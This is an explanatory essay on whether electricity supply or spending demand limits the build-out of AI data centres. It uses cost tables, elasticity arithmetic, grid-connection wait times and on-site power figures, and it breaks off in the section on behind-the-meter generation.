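# Does demand or electricity limit the growth of AI computing, and what would diminishing returns look like?

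## What is being built, and what would it mean for power or demand to limit it?

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Training builds a model by having it learn patterns from vast amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody sends it a question or a task. Specialised chips do both jobs, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, along with chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. "AI compute" means the computing work these chips can do and, loosely, the stock of chips itself.

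Companies are now adding such sites by the gigawatt, and those who follow the build-out disagree about what sets its pace. The most common answer is electricity. Others think buyers will get the electricity somehow, so the pace depends on how much they want to spend. Still others doubt there will be enough paying work to fill the buildings. People use the word "demand" in the last two answers with nearly opposite meanings, so they often misunderstand each other.

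### What a gigawatt of data centre contains

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard model holds 72 GPUs, placed close together so that they can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the processors in one rack use more than 100 kilowatts. That is as much as 100 American homes use, and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat on to water, and release it outdoors. Diesel generators stand by in case the main supply fails. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, costs about $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, takes around two years to build, and will need as much electricity as Seattle.

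The size of this construction is given in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power, partly because available power determines where anyone can build. Thirty GW would be about 5% of average US generation and about 90% of Britain's. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power from permits and satellite pictures of the cooling equipment. A count of chips means little because chips differ so much, so researchers often convert them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

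Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure, because sites with the same power can have different amounts of computing capacity. Epoch AI lists the largest AI data centre known in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts and about 0.8 million. Colossus 2 therefore has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt.

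The two figures just given are IT capacity, which covers only the chips, servers and network gear. The whole site needs more power. Epoch AI calculated how much more for a site with Nvidia's racks at peak load. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as their GPUs, other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, so the whole site draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs. A data centre that draws 1 GW in total therefore has about 0.7 GW of IT capacity, and only about 0.4 GW goes to the GPUs.

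### How much exists, and how much is coming

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW to run at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It took sales from the five largest chipmakers since 2022, multiplied each chip by its rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to account for everything else on site. The estimate includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed, and it assumes that every chip runs at full power at once. Epoch AI put the total stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025.

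Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that data-centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year. That would put the total near 60 GW by the end of 2026, though this figure is extrapolated rather than counted. Computing grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, while the capacity to run models for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times.

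Large sites are easier to count. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres, which had 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of total site capacity in late 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks 93 such sites by satellite and put their capacity at 17 GW in September 2026, a tenfold rise in 24 months. It expects them to reach about 50 GW when finished. The size of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

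Energy agencies prefer to measure electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a terawatt-hour measures how much it uses in total. A site that draws 1 GW without a break for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh. Real sites use less, because chips sit idle and need maintenance. Epoch AI puts average use at 60–80% of capacity, or 5 to 7 TWh a year for each gigawatt.

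Data centres of all kinds, including those that serve email and films, used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Total data-centre use grew 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused sites grew 50%.

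In November 2026 the IEA projected that data center electricity consumption would reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the rise, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported. Earlier in the year it had projected 950 TWh. Neither figure measures how much AI the world wants, though both get quoted that way. The 1,000 TWh comes from the agency's "stated policies" scenario, which, as Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains, includes policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force. More importantly, the IEA lowered the projection to account for shortages, writing that bottlenecks in chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". Consumption without shortages would presumably be higher, but the projection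 doesn't show by how much.

Forecasts of capacity vary more than forecasts of energy. The IEA counts 120 GW of data centres of all kinds today and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, for a total of 240 GW, with 75% of the addition for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The consulting firm Roland Berger's article *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) forecasts 165 GW for 2030. The gap of 75 GW is more than twice the total AI capacity in 2025, but it might be mostly a matter of definition, because Roland Berger does not specify whether its figure covers IT capacity or whole sites. If it covers IT capacity, multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and losses gives 231 GW for whole sites. The two forecasts may also disagree.

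### Ovens, flour and customers

Suppose a bakery has two ovens that can each bake 100 loaves a day. Flour is scarce in the region and its price has doubled, but with effort the baker can get enough for 260 loaves. About 300 people would buy a loaf at the current price. The bakery sells 200 loaves because its ovens can't bake more.

The baker complains about flour, which is scarce, but another sack would sit unused. The ovens are the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise the total if a little more of it were available. A third oven would raise the total to 260 loaves, at which point flour would become the binding constraint. With more flour as well, the number of customers would limit the total to 300.

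So high prices and loud complaints show that an input is scarce, but they are weak evidence that it limits how many data centres get built. The IEA names grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment as things that hold data centres back. All four may well be scarce, but nobody can tell from the list which shortage, if relieved, would lead to more data centres. The answer can also differ from site to site, since one builder may be waiting for a transformer while another waits for chips.

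It also matters whether paying more can end the shortage. Suppose flour costs 30 cents a loaf and bread sells for $5. If the cost of flour doubles to 60 cents, the baker will still bake as many loaves as before. But if the mill can't deliver until Thursday at any price, there is no bread on Wednesday. An input that is a tiny part of the cost can still hold up production if money can't get it delivered sooner. Much of the argument about electricity is over whether paying more can get it soon enough.

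Suppose flour is plentiful again and the baker is deciding how many ovens to own. Each costs $150 a day, of which $100 pays for the oven and $50 covers the running costs of flour, fuel and wages. The first oven's bread goes to people who queue at seven in the morning, and the fourth's goes into the discount basket.

| Oven | Adds to the day's takings | Left after the full cost of $150 |
|---|---|---|
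| First | $500 | $350 |
| Second | $400 | $250 |
| Third | $250 | $100 |
| Fourth | $120 | −$30 |

The right-hand numbers depend on the marginal value of an oven, which is the amount one more oven adds. The third oven adds $250, although the average over all three is $383, so anyone who looks only at the average will buy too many. Economists call the steady fall down the middle column diminishing returns. That fall alone is no reason to stop buying, since the third oven adds half as much as the first and still pays for itself.

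Whether the baker should buy the third oven depends on what else the money could buy. If a coffee machine with the same daily cost would make a $120 profit, the third oven is a mistake despite its $100 profit. The $120 is the oven's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. A chip has an opportunity cost too, because an hour spent training next year's model can't be sold to users.

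Saturation is the point where one more unit earns less than its full cost, and the bakery reaches it at the fourth oven. The baker should not buy that oven. But a baker who has already bought it should keep using it, because it brings in $120 and costs $50 to run, and the $100 for the oven is owed either way. If every bakery in town buys one oven too many, there will be a glut, with so many spare ovens that anyone can rent one for little more than the cost of running it.

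For data centres, the equivalent of one more oven is one more gigawatt of capacity, including the chips and building. Saturation is the point where that gigawatt earns less than its full cost. In a glut, chip rent, the hourly price of renting a chip such as an H100, falls towards running cost, which is mostly electricity and upkeep. Owners keep their chips busy on both sides of the saturation point as long as rent covers running cost, just as the baker keeps the fourth oven hot, so data centres can be full even if building them was not sensible.

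### Three answers, two of them called "demand"

If a grid operator connected a spare gigawatt tomorrow, at an ordinary price, to a site ready for chips, what would happen to the world's AI capacity?

If power is the limit, an extra gigawatt of supply would be filled with chips at once, and the world would end up with a gigawatt more AI computing than it would have had. Roland Berger calls electricity the real constraint on AI, but it means both grid connections and the difficulty of powering and cooling racks that draw 200 kilowatts or more. The second is an engineering problem, and it does not cap total capacity in the same way. It is also a market for makers of cooling equipment, to whom the article is addressed. Works in Progress, a magazine, argues more carefully that America is short of grid connections rather than energy, because grid operators must study how each new plant or data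 centre will change the flows of power and have a backlog of these studies.

AI companies have made the argument too. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and that the energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used a version of the argument to predict that China will win the AI race because China builds power plants much faster. Some evidence supports this argument. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, although the IEA expects that developers will not build all of them.

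If demand is the limit in the first sense, a spare gigawatt would hardly change the total by 2030. Chips would go into it, but the buyer would have found power anyway, somewhat later and at a higher price. The total would change if buyers wanted to spend more or less. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view. It argues that power costs so much less than chips that anyone willing to buy the chips will pay a premium for the power, using on-site gas turbines, solar panels, or deals to cut consumption when the grid is under strain. Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, agrees. On this view, demand is very strong. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

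These two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Epoch AI concedes that power will add months to construction, though not years. Electricity could limit growth this winter even if spending determines the total for 2030. The main question is how long each delay lasts and whether it ends before the next one starts.

In the second sense of "demand is the limit", a spare gigawatt loses money because useful demand is too weak for what companies already plan. It either stands half empty or fills up with work worth less than the chips cost. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), takes this view in *AI Electricity use*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He estimates that AI now uses about 1% of US electricity, and that AI companies' market values imply growth far beyond what he thinks customers will pay for. His argument depends on that judgment about customers, which he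 says rests on introspection and casual observation, so its support is thin. Strong sales today do not refute it, because it is a claim about the future.

So both camps can say that demand sets the limit but disagree about nearly everything else. Epoch AI's writers expect that more money would bring more capacity, and that buyers have good reason to spend it. John Q expects the money to run out when investors notice that the customers have not come, leaving gas-fired power stations that nobody needs. He also thinks that if AI did grow enough to justify those market values, the extra load would equal half of current US electricity demand, which he calls "utterly impossible" to supply.

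## What does electricity cost next to everything else in an AI data centre?

Buyers can ignore the price of electricity only if electricity is cheap compared with everything else they buy. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of IT capacity costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The estimate is for a site that contains only Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, takes all its electricity from the grid, and belongs to a hyperscaler (a company such as Microsoft or Google that runs very large cloud data centres).

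### The bill for one gigawatt

Most of the $8.5 billion comes from servers and buildings, which the owner pays for up front. Epoch AI converts each purchase into equal yearly payments that would repay it, with a return to investors, over its useful life. The payments come to $24 a year for every $100 of servers and network gear, but only $13 for every $100 of building, because buildings last longer.

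Electricity is simpler. The computing equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% over the year. That is well below the 40% they add at peak load, which is what builders have to size the site for. So the site uses

1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh a year.

The electricity costs $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a 2024 industrial price that Epoch AI weighted towards the states with the most data centres.

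According to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, servers take 60% of the same total. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes construction costs $10 million per megawatt in America, or about $1.3 billion a year using Epoch AI's method. Combining two sources this way gives a rough breakdown of the costs.

| Item | Cost a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
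| Chips and servers | $5.1bn | 60% |
| Building, with cooling and electrical equipment | $1.3bn | 15% |
| Network gear, upkeep, taxes, staff, land, water | $1.5bn | 18% |
| Electricity | $0.6bn | 7% |
| Total | $8.5bn | 100% |

Staff share the third row with five other things, so their pay can't amount to much.

Epoch AI claimed in its earlier essay on America's power supply that chips cost about ten times as much as power. In the table, the ratio is nearly nine. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites an estimate of about seven from the investment firm New Street Research. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in an interview with McKenzie (*The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist*) that chips make up 80% of the full cost of ownership. McKenzie adds that this is not at all true of ordinary data centres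 or Bitcoin mining, so intuitions from those businesses are misleading here.

The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how long an AI chip stays useful, but electricity is a small share of the cost at any plausible lifespan. If the IT equipment lasts three years instead of the period Epoch AI assumes, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity falls to under 5% of that. If it lasts seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and electricity rises to a little over 8%.

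### What happens if electricity gets dearer

Since electricity is one line in the bill, raising its price is simple arithmetic.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity, a year | Whole site, a year | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents | $0.59bn | $8.5bn | – |
| 16.7 cents (doubled) | $1.18bn | $9.1bn | 7% |
| 25.0 cents (tripled) | $1.77bn | $9.7bn | 14% |

Electricity would have to reach about 72 cents, more than eight times the starting price, before it cost as much as the servers.

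Some buyers already face a tripled price. theCUBE Research calculates that one of Nvidia's racks would use $116,000 of electricity a year at the average American industrial price and $397,000 at Ireland's published rate, which is 3.4 times as much. The Irish price would add 17% to the total cost of Epoch AI's gigawatt data centre. theCUBE Research thinks a price gap that large determines whether a business works. That could be true for a company that rents out chips at a thin margin, though large buyers negotiate prices well below the published ones.

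theCUBE Research has a better objection, which is that the 7% depends on counting the chips. Leave them out and electricity looms large. It cites David Leitch of ITK Research, who modelled a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100 chips and found that energy was about 9% of its total cost over four years but about 32% of its cash running costs. The consulting firm McKinsey compared countries from the point of view of a landlord whose tenants bring their own chips, and there electricity prices and cooling needs explain the differences in cost.

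Each way of counting suits a different decision. A company deciding whether to build a site has not yet bought the chips, so it should look at the full cost, of which electricity is 7%. A company deciding whether to keep old chips switched on has already bought them, so only the running cost matters, and electricity can be a third or more of that. Expensive power may therefore lead companies to retire old chips early but do little to discourage them from buying new ones.

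### How demand for power depends on demand for AI

Data centres need electricity to run the computing behind AI services, so their demand for power comes from customers' demand for those services. Economists call this derived demand, and we can use it to estimate how much less electricity builders would buy if its price rose.

Suppose the price of electricity rises by 1%. Electricity is 7% of the cost of computing, so computing gets 0.07% dearer. If sellers pass that on, customers buy less computing, and how much less depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1%. Take 1.5 as an illustration. Customers then buy about 0.1% less computing, and if each unit of computing needs a fixed amount of electricity, builders buy about 0.1% less electricity too. In general:

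elasticity of demand for an input ≈ its share of cost × elasticity of demand for the product

0.07 × 1.5 ≈ 0.1

The 1.5 is an assumption, but the conclusion would hold even if customers were twice as sensitive to price, because the answer would still be only 0.2.

For large price changes, it is better to start from the total cost. Doubling the electricity price makes computing 7% more expensive, and at an elasticity of 1.5 customers buy about 10% less of it. Tripling it makes computing 14% more expensive, and customers buy about 18% less. While the power that AI data centres need doubles every year, an 18% cut sets that growth back by only three and a half months.

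The formula assumes that builders can't get the same computing out of less electricity, but to some extent they can, by buying more efficient chips, running chips at lower power or scrapping old ones sooner. Allowing for this adds a term equal to the other inputs' share of the cost multiplied by the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another. Even a low elasticity of 0.1 would roughly double the answer, to 0.2. Builders can also use extra electricity in place of better chips. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei's main AI system does nearly twice the computing of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but needs about four times the power. Chinese companies do this because of American export controls, not because power is cheap.

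Electricity's share of total cost rises with its price. If the price triples, electricity makes up 18% of the total, and a further 1% price rise then increases total cost by more than twice the percentage that the first 1% did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all costs matter less when data centres earn very high profits, and that the price of power matters more when margins are thin. A seller with a high margin can absorb a rise in the price of power without charging customers more.

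The formula also assumes that builders can get all the other inputs at a steady price. If chipmakers can supply only a limited number of chips, higher electricity prices might only reduce what buyers will pay for each chip, and the number of data centres would stay the same. The formula also assumes that anyone who pays the price gets the electricity, so it doesn't apply where builders must queue for power.

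### What a year without power costs

If a data centre could be earning money but has no grid connection, its owner can wait for one or build a power plant next to the site. The opportunity cost of waiting is the income the site would otherwise have earned.

In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimate that a power plant able to run 1 GW of IT capacity with no grid connection costs about $5 billion. They say the same gigawatt can bring in up to $100 billion a year when it runs AI models for paying customers.

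Dividing that revenue by the 7.1 TWh in Epoch AI's estimate gives about $14,100 per megawatt-hour, while the electricity costs $83 per megawatt-hour. The site takes in $274 million a day, so 18 days of revenue cover the plant. Holbrook and colleagues say 20 days, which fits if about a tenth of revenue goes on costs, as their gross margin of over 90% implies.

At a tenth of that revenue, $10 billion a year, each megawatt-hour would still bring in $1,410, 17 times its cost. Paying for the plant would take 183 days of revenue.

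But comparing the plant's cost with revenue alone makes the plant look easier to justify than it is, because the same revenue has to pay for the chips. This hardly matters if revenue is $100 billion a year, since the profit left after the site's annual costs of $8.5 billion would cover the plant in 20 days. If revenue is $10 billion a year, only $1.5 billion is left, and covering the plant takes more than three years. The price of power can also matter when profit is this small, as doubling it would use up about 40% of the profit and tripling it nearly 80%.

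Delay also costs more once the chips have arrived, because the owner must keep paying for almost everything except electricity, up to about $7.9 billion a year, or $660 million a month, while earning nothing. A tripled electricity price adds only $98 million a month, so one idle month costs as much as nearly seven months of that increase, before counting lost sales. Builders know this, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so some delayed projects have little money tied up.

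Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a much lower cost of delay than SemiAnalysis's figures suggest. They modelled a hypothetical 100 MW site over twelve years of operation, including the value of whatever remains at the end, and found that a year's delay would cut its total value of about $10 billion by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity for the whole life of the site would cut it by $441 million. They conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the American price for power to open one year sooner.

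Multiplied by ten, the cost of a year's delay is about $5.4 billion per gigawatt, close to the price of the on-site plant. On these numbers the plant is worth buying if it saves about a year, while on SemiAnalysis's it only has to save three weeks. The difference comes mostly from their assumptions about income during the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat it as postponed, so a site that opens a year late still earns what it would have earned and loses mainly a year's return on the money, which they put at 6%. SemiAnalysis, with its 20-day payback, treats the income from each day without power as lost for good.

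Which is closer to the true cost depends on the buyer. A landlord with patient tenants mostly loses time. An AI company loses more, because its customers can go to a rival that has capacity and because it needs computing to build its next model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this as a reason delay hurts, but it is hard to quantify. The true cost for a leading AI company is presumably between the two.

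### How far to trust the $100 billion

The $100 billion is an upper figure for paid use of the best models through an API, which lets other companies' software send work to a model. It doesn't represent the average AI chip, because AI companies use a large part of their computing for training and experiments that no customer pays for, and Ostrovsky notes that over 90% of American AI users are on free chatbots.

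Other estimates are all lower. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, in an interview quoted by the investor Tunguz. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a monthly income from renting out new Nvidia chips that works out at nearly $24 billion per gigawatt a year, and they expect it to fall as better chips come out. Microsoft rents capacity to OpenAI for about $14 billion per gigawatt a year, according to SemiAnalysis. It is often unclear whether a gigawatt in these sources means IT capacity or the whole site. The table treats them all as IT capacity, so its figures could be off by a factor of 1.4.

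| Revenue per GW a year | What it describes | Revenue per MWh | Days of revenue to cover a $5bn plant | Days of profit to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | Paid use of the best models, upper figure | $14,100 | 18 | 20 |
| $50bn | Anthropic's best, as Patel put it | $7,100 | 37 | 44 |
| $24bn | Renting out new Nvidia chips | $3,400 | 76 | 118 |
| $14bn | Microsoft's capacity let to OpenAI | $2,000 | 130 | 332 |
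| $10bn | A tenth of the upper figure | $1,400 | 183 | 1,217 |

Profit here means revenue minus Epoch AI's $8.5 billion.

An AI company earns much less per gigawatt overall than its best chips do. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter article, divided each company's revenue by all its computing capacity, including what it uses for training, and got about $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and about $13 billion for OpenAI. Both figures are probably too high, because the article divides April 2026 revenue by 2025 capacity, and both companies have been adding capacity. The Anthropic figure also relies on a capacity estimate from OpenAI, its rival.

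SemiAnalysis also has a financial interest in the subject. According to InfoQ, one of its staff told a conference that its core business is selling research to investors and companies in the industry. The $100 billion comes from its "tokenomics" model, which it sells as a workbook, so most readers can't check the steps. Its clients risk money on its numbers, which gives it reason to get them right, but it also has reason to keep the subject exciting.

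Some evidence supports the very high margins. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimated margins of 83–89% on Anthropic's API prices, based on guesses about the size of its models. SemiAnalysis reported in May 2026 that margins on running models had risen from under 40% to over 70%, and by September it put them at over 90%. Either margins rose that fast or the 70% and 90% figures measure different things. If they did rise that fast, they could also fall fast, and in any case the next gigawatt would earn less than the best one does today.

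If SemiAnalysis's $100 billion estimate is four times too high for a typical new site, the site would earn around $24 billion a year and break even with electricity at about $2,300 per megawatt-hour, 27 times the price Epoch AI assumes. The argument that electricity prices don't deter builders therefore doesn't depend on the $100 billion estimate. It begins to weaken only near the bottom of the table, where a site that earns $10 billion a year breaks even at about $295 per megawatt-hour, three and a half times Epoch AI's price.

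On-site power costs far less than that. theCUBE Research cites an estimate from the Dutch bank Rabobank of $101–107 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas in its fifth year, compared with $86 for grid power. Since electricity is 7% of the cost of the site, this 17–24% premium adds less than 2% to the total.

### Paying for power and getting it

A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power ready for a GPU will find customers, whatever the power costs. Both sides of the argument about electricity could cite him, because he agrees with Epoch AI that the price is irrelevant but says this is because power that is ready to use is so hard to find.

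The cost breakdown shows only how much buyers would pay for electricity, which can be cheap and still arrive too late. A large profit per megawatt-hour doesn't prove that electricity is the scarce input either, because the calculation attributes all the profit to electricity, and the same calculation for chips would attribute all of it to chips.

Paying more does speed things up, to a point. Holbrook and colleagues describe a second-hand market in delivery slots for gas turbines, where one buyer paid 16% over the fixed price, or 46% once all the costs were included. That is cheap compared with the revenues above. But if one AI company buys a slot from another, the world's total AI computing doesn't grow. If the seller is an electric utility, AI gains a turbine that would have supplied everybody else. The total supply of generating equipment grows only when factories make more turbines and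 engines, which they are doing, though it takes time.

Often a developer has to raise the $5 billion, while the AI company that rents the site earns the revenue. Lenders want to see a signed tenant, tenants want a believable timetable, and the developer needs cash for equipment deposits before it can offer one. Holbrook and colleagues say that the upfront cost blocks many projects. A plant that would earn back its cost in weeks can still go unbuilt because nobody will lend to its developer.

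Some power prices have already jumped without putting builders off. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available at peak times. The price rose elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, according to theCUBE Research. A site that draws 1.4 GW at peak would pay about $166 million a year instead of $15 million. That adds less than 2% to Epoch AI's cost estimate for a gigawatt data centre, too little to deter a sensible builder. The last three auctions also hit a price cap, so the price could not rise to the level that would match supply with demand.

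Electricity's small share of costs weakens the optimists' case, because it means builders barely cut back when the price of power rises. At an elasticity of about 0.1, if supply fell 10% short of what builders wanted, the price would have to double to bring demand down to match, and an 18% shortfall would require it to triple. Utilities mostly sell at regulated rates that don't double to clear a shortage, and regulators would be unlikely to allow such increases. Builders have to queue for power instead, even those willing to pay ten times the price.

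## How long do shortages of power delay new capacity?

A developer who asks for a few hundred megawatts must first wait while the grid operator studies how the new load would affect nearby lines and power stations. The operator has to study hopeless applications as well as serious ones. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times its record demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) give this figure in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, another SemiAnalysis article, and think 311 GW of it is "phantom" demand with no real project behind it.

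### From an empty field to live power

After the study, the utility has to build whatever is missing. A large site usually needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use, and breakers that cut the supply if there is a fault. Somebody must also build a power station if the region is short of generation, and more lines if the existing ones are full.

*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, at three to four years, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) gives four to five years for transformers. A 451 Research report distributed by the turbine maker GE Vernova found that grid connections often take one to four years. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects new long-distance power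 lines to take five to ten years, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*.

| What a site may have to wait for | Wait | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1–4 years, sometimes over 5 | 451 Research |
| Grid connection in the most crowded cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Large transformers | 3–5 years | Ontiveros and colleagues; Kennedy |
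| Large, efficient gas power station | 4–6 years | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Long-distance transmission lines | 5–10 years | Wood Mackenzie |

The waits overlap, so the site can't open until the longest one ends. That wait can be for something small. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote three to five years for a bushing, a single part of a transformer, and the transformer can't be finished without it.

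OpenAI's Abilene site takes around two years to build, so a developer who orders everything on the same day could easily end up with a finished building and no electricity. Utilities also miss their own dates. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, later says 2029 because it can't get the equipment sooner, and often pays no penalty for the delay.

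These waits matter because AI's need for power has roughly doubled every year. A power station that opens in 2026 after four years of work was started in 2022, when the load was about a sixteenth as large. No utility would have won approval in 2022 to build for sixteen times the existing load, and spending more in 2026 can't make up for not having started then. This is the best argument that power limits growth, and it holds even if electricity is cheap.

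Grid operators count only the part of a new power station's output that they can rely on when supply is tightest, which for a solar farm can be close to nothing. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add about 15 GW of this reliable capacity a year for all users, while it adds 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect spare capacity to run out by 2027. In PJM, the capacity auction for 2027/28 already fell about 6.5 GW short of the reliability target.

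Faster grid connection studies would do only a limited amount to speed up new capacity. About 57 GW of new generation has cleared PJM's studies, but since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had signed connection agreements, largely because of problems with permits, late equipment and financing.

### Late compared with what?

The insurance broker Howden calculated that the power going to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). The growth rates differ about tenfold, but TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* wrongly presents this as demand being ten times capacity.

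The comparison is also less alarming than it sounds, because data centres took only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. A 19% increase on that is about 1% of total capacity, while the grid grows by 2% a year. At those rates, data centres' yearly growth would overtake the grid's in about 2030, when their share passes 10.5%. It will happen earlier than that, because other users also need some of the new capacity and AI is growing much faster than 19% a year.

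Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share at 5%. They are not required to keep it there, and Howden thinks the 110 GW is unlikely. It expects data centres to rely more on the grid and to build less where power is short, according to ServerNews' *Энергопотребление ЦОД в США растёт в 10 раз быстрее, чем мощности электросетей*. It expects connection delays of two to six years for the largest projects.

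Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm, told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that developers are counting on. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to a working site, so many of those timetables were probably unrealistic from the start. Burke's estimate deserves attention because insurers hear about problems early, but they also do more business when people worry about them.

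On 28 October 2026, Microsoft reported quarterly capital spending of $45.2 billion, against a target of about $50 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed", according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. She cut the forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, Mint reported. She did not attribute the delays to power, though Mint speculated that electricity shortages and local opposition might have caused them.

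The late suppliers were "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips. Later reports give several causes for the delays. *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that relayed Bloomberg's reporting, describes a generator fire at IREN's Texas site in April, late hardware in August and then a problem with the cabling between servers. IREN says the latest delay came from Microsoft's requests to change the network design, according to Mehraj's *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*. Power was clearly the problem in Essex, England, where Microsoft walked away from an Nscale site after the grid connection slipped into the 2030s.

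Different problems have delayed Nebius's site for Microsoft at Vineland, New Jersey, at different times. Its developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took far longer to fit than the shell took to build. That is still very fast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) lists 50 MW of IT power running there in August. Nebius was also fined $1 million for running generators without a permit. The 300 MW site is now waiting for its grid connection, according to *Bauverzug*, an article on the German site Börsennews.

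### Making the electricity on site

Many builders have stopped waiting for the grid. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the data centre's side of the electricity meter. Buyers placed about 20 GW of those orders in the second quarter of 2026. But Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of IT capacity to be running on such plants by the end of the year.

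The two numbers measure different things, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A site without a grid connection needs enough generators to cover cooling and losses as well as its computers, plus spares. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT capacity and more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines, which total at least 2.1 GW. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 GW of generation for 1.3 GW of IT capacity. At those ratios, 75 GW of equipment would serve 40 to 50 GW of IT capacity. S&P Global, a financial data company, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It counts 180 GW of projects that plan to build power alongside the data centre, and expects about 50 GW of that within five years.

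Getting there means clearing several hurdles, and money helps with some of them far more than others.

Someone must raise about $5 billion per gigawatt before any revenue arrives. One solution is a new kind of supplier, such as VoltaGrid, that sells power instead of equipment. It guarantees capacity under a long contract and can truck in compressed gas until the pipeline is ready.

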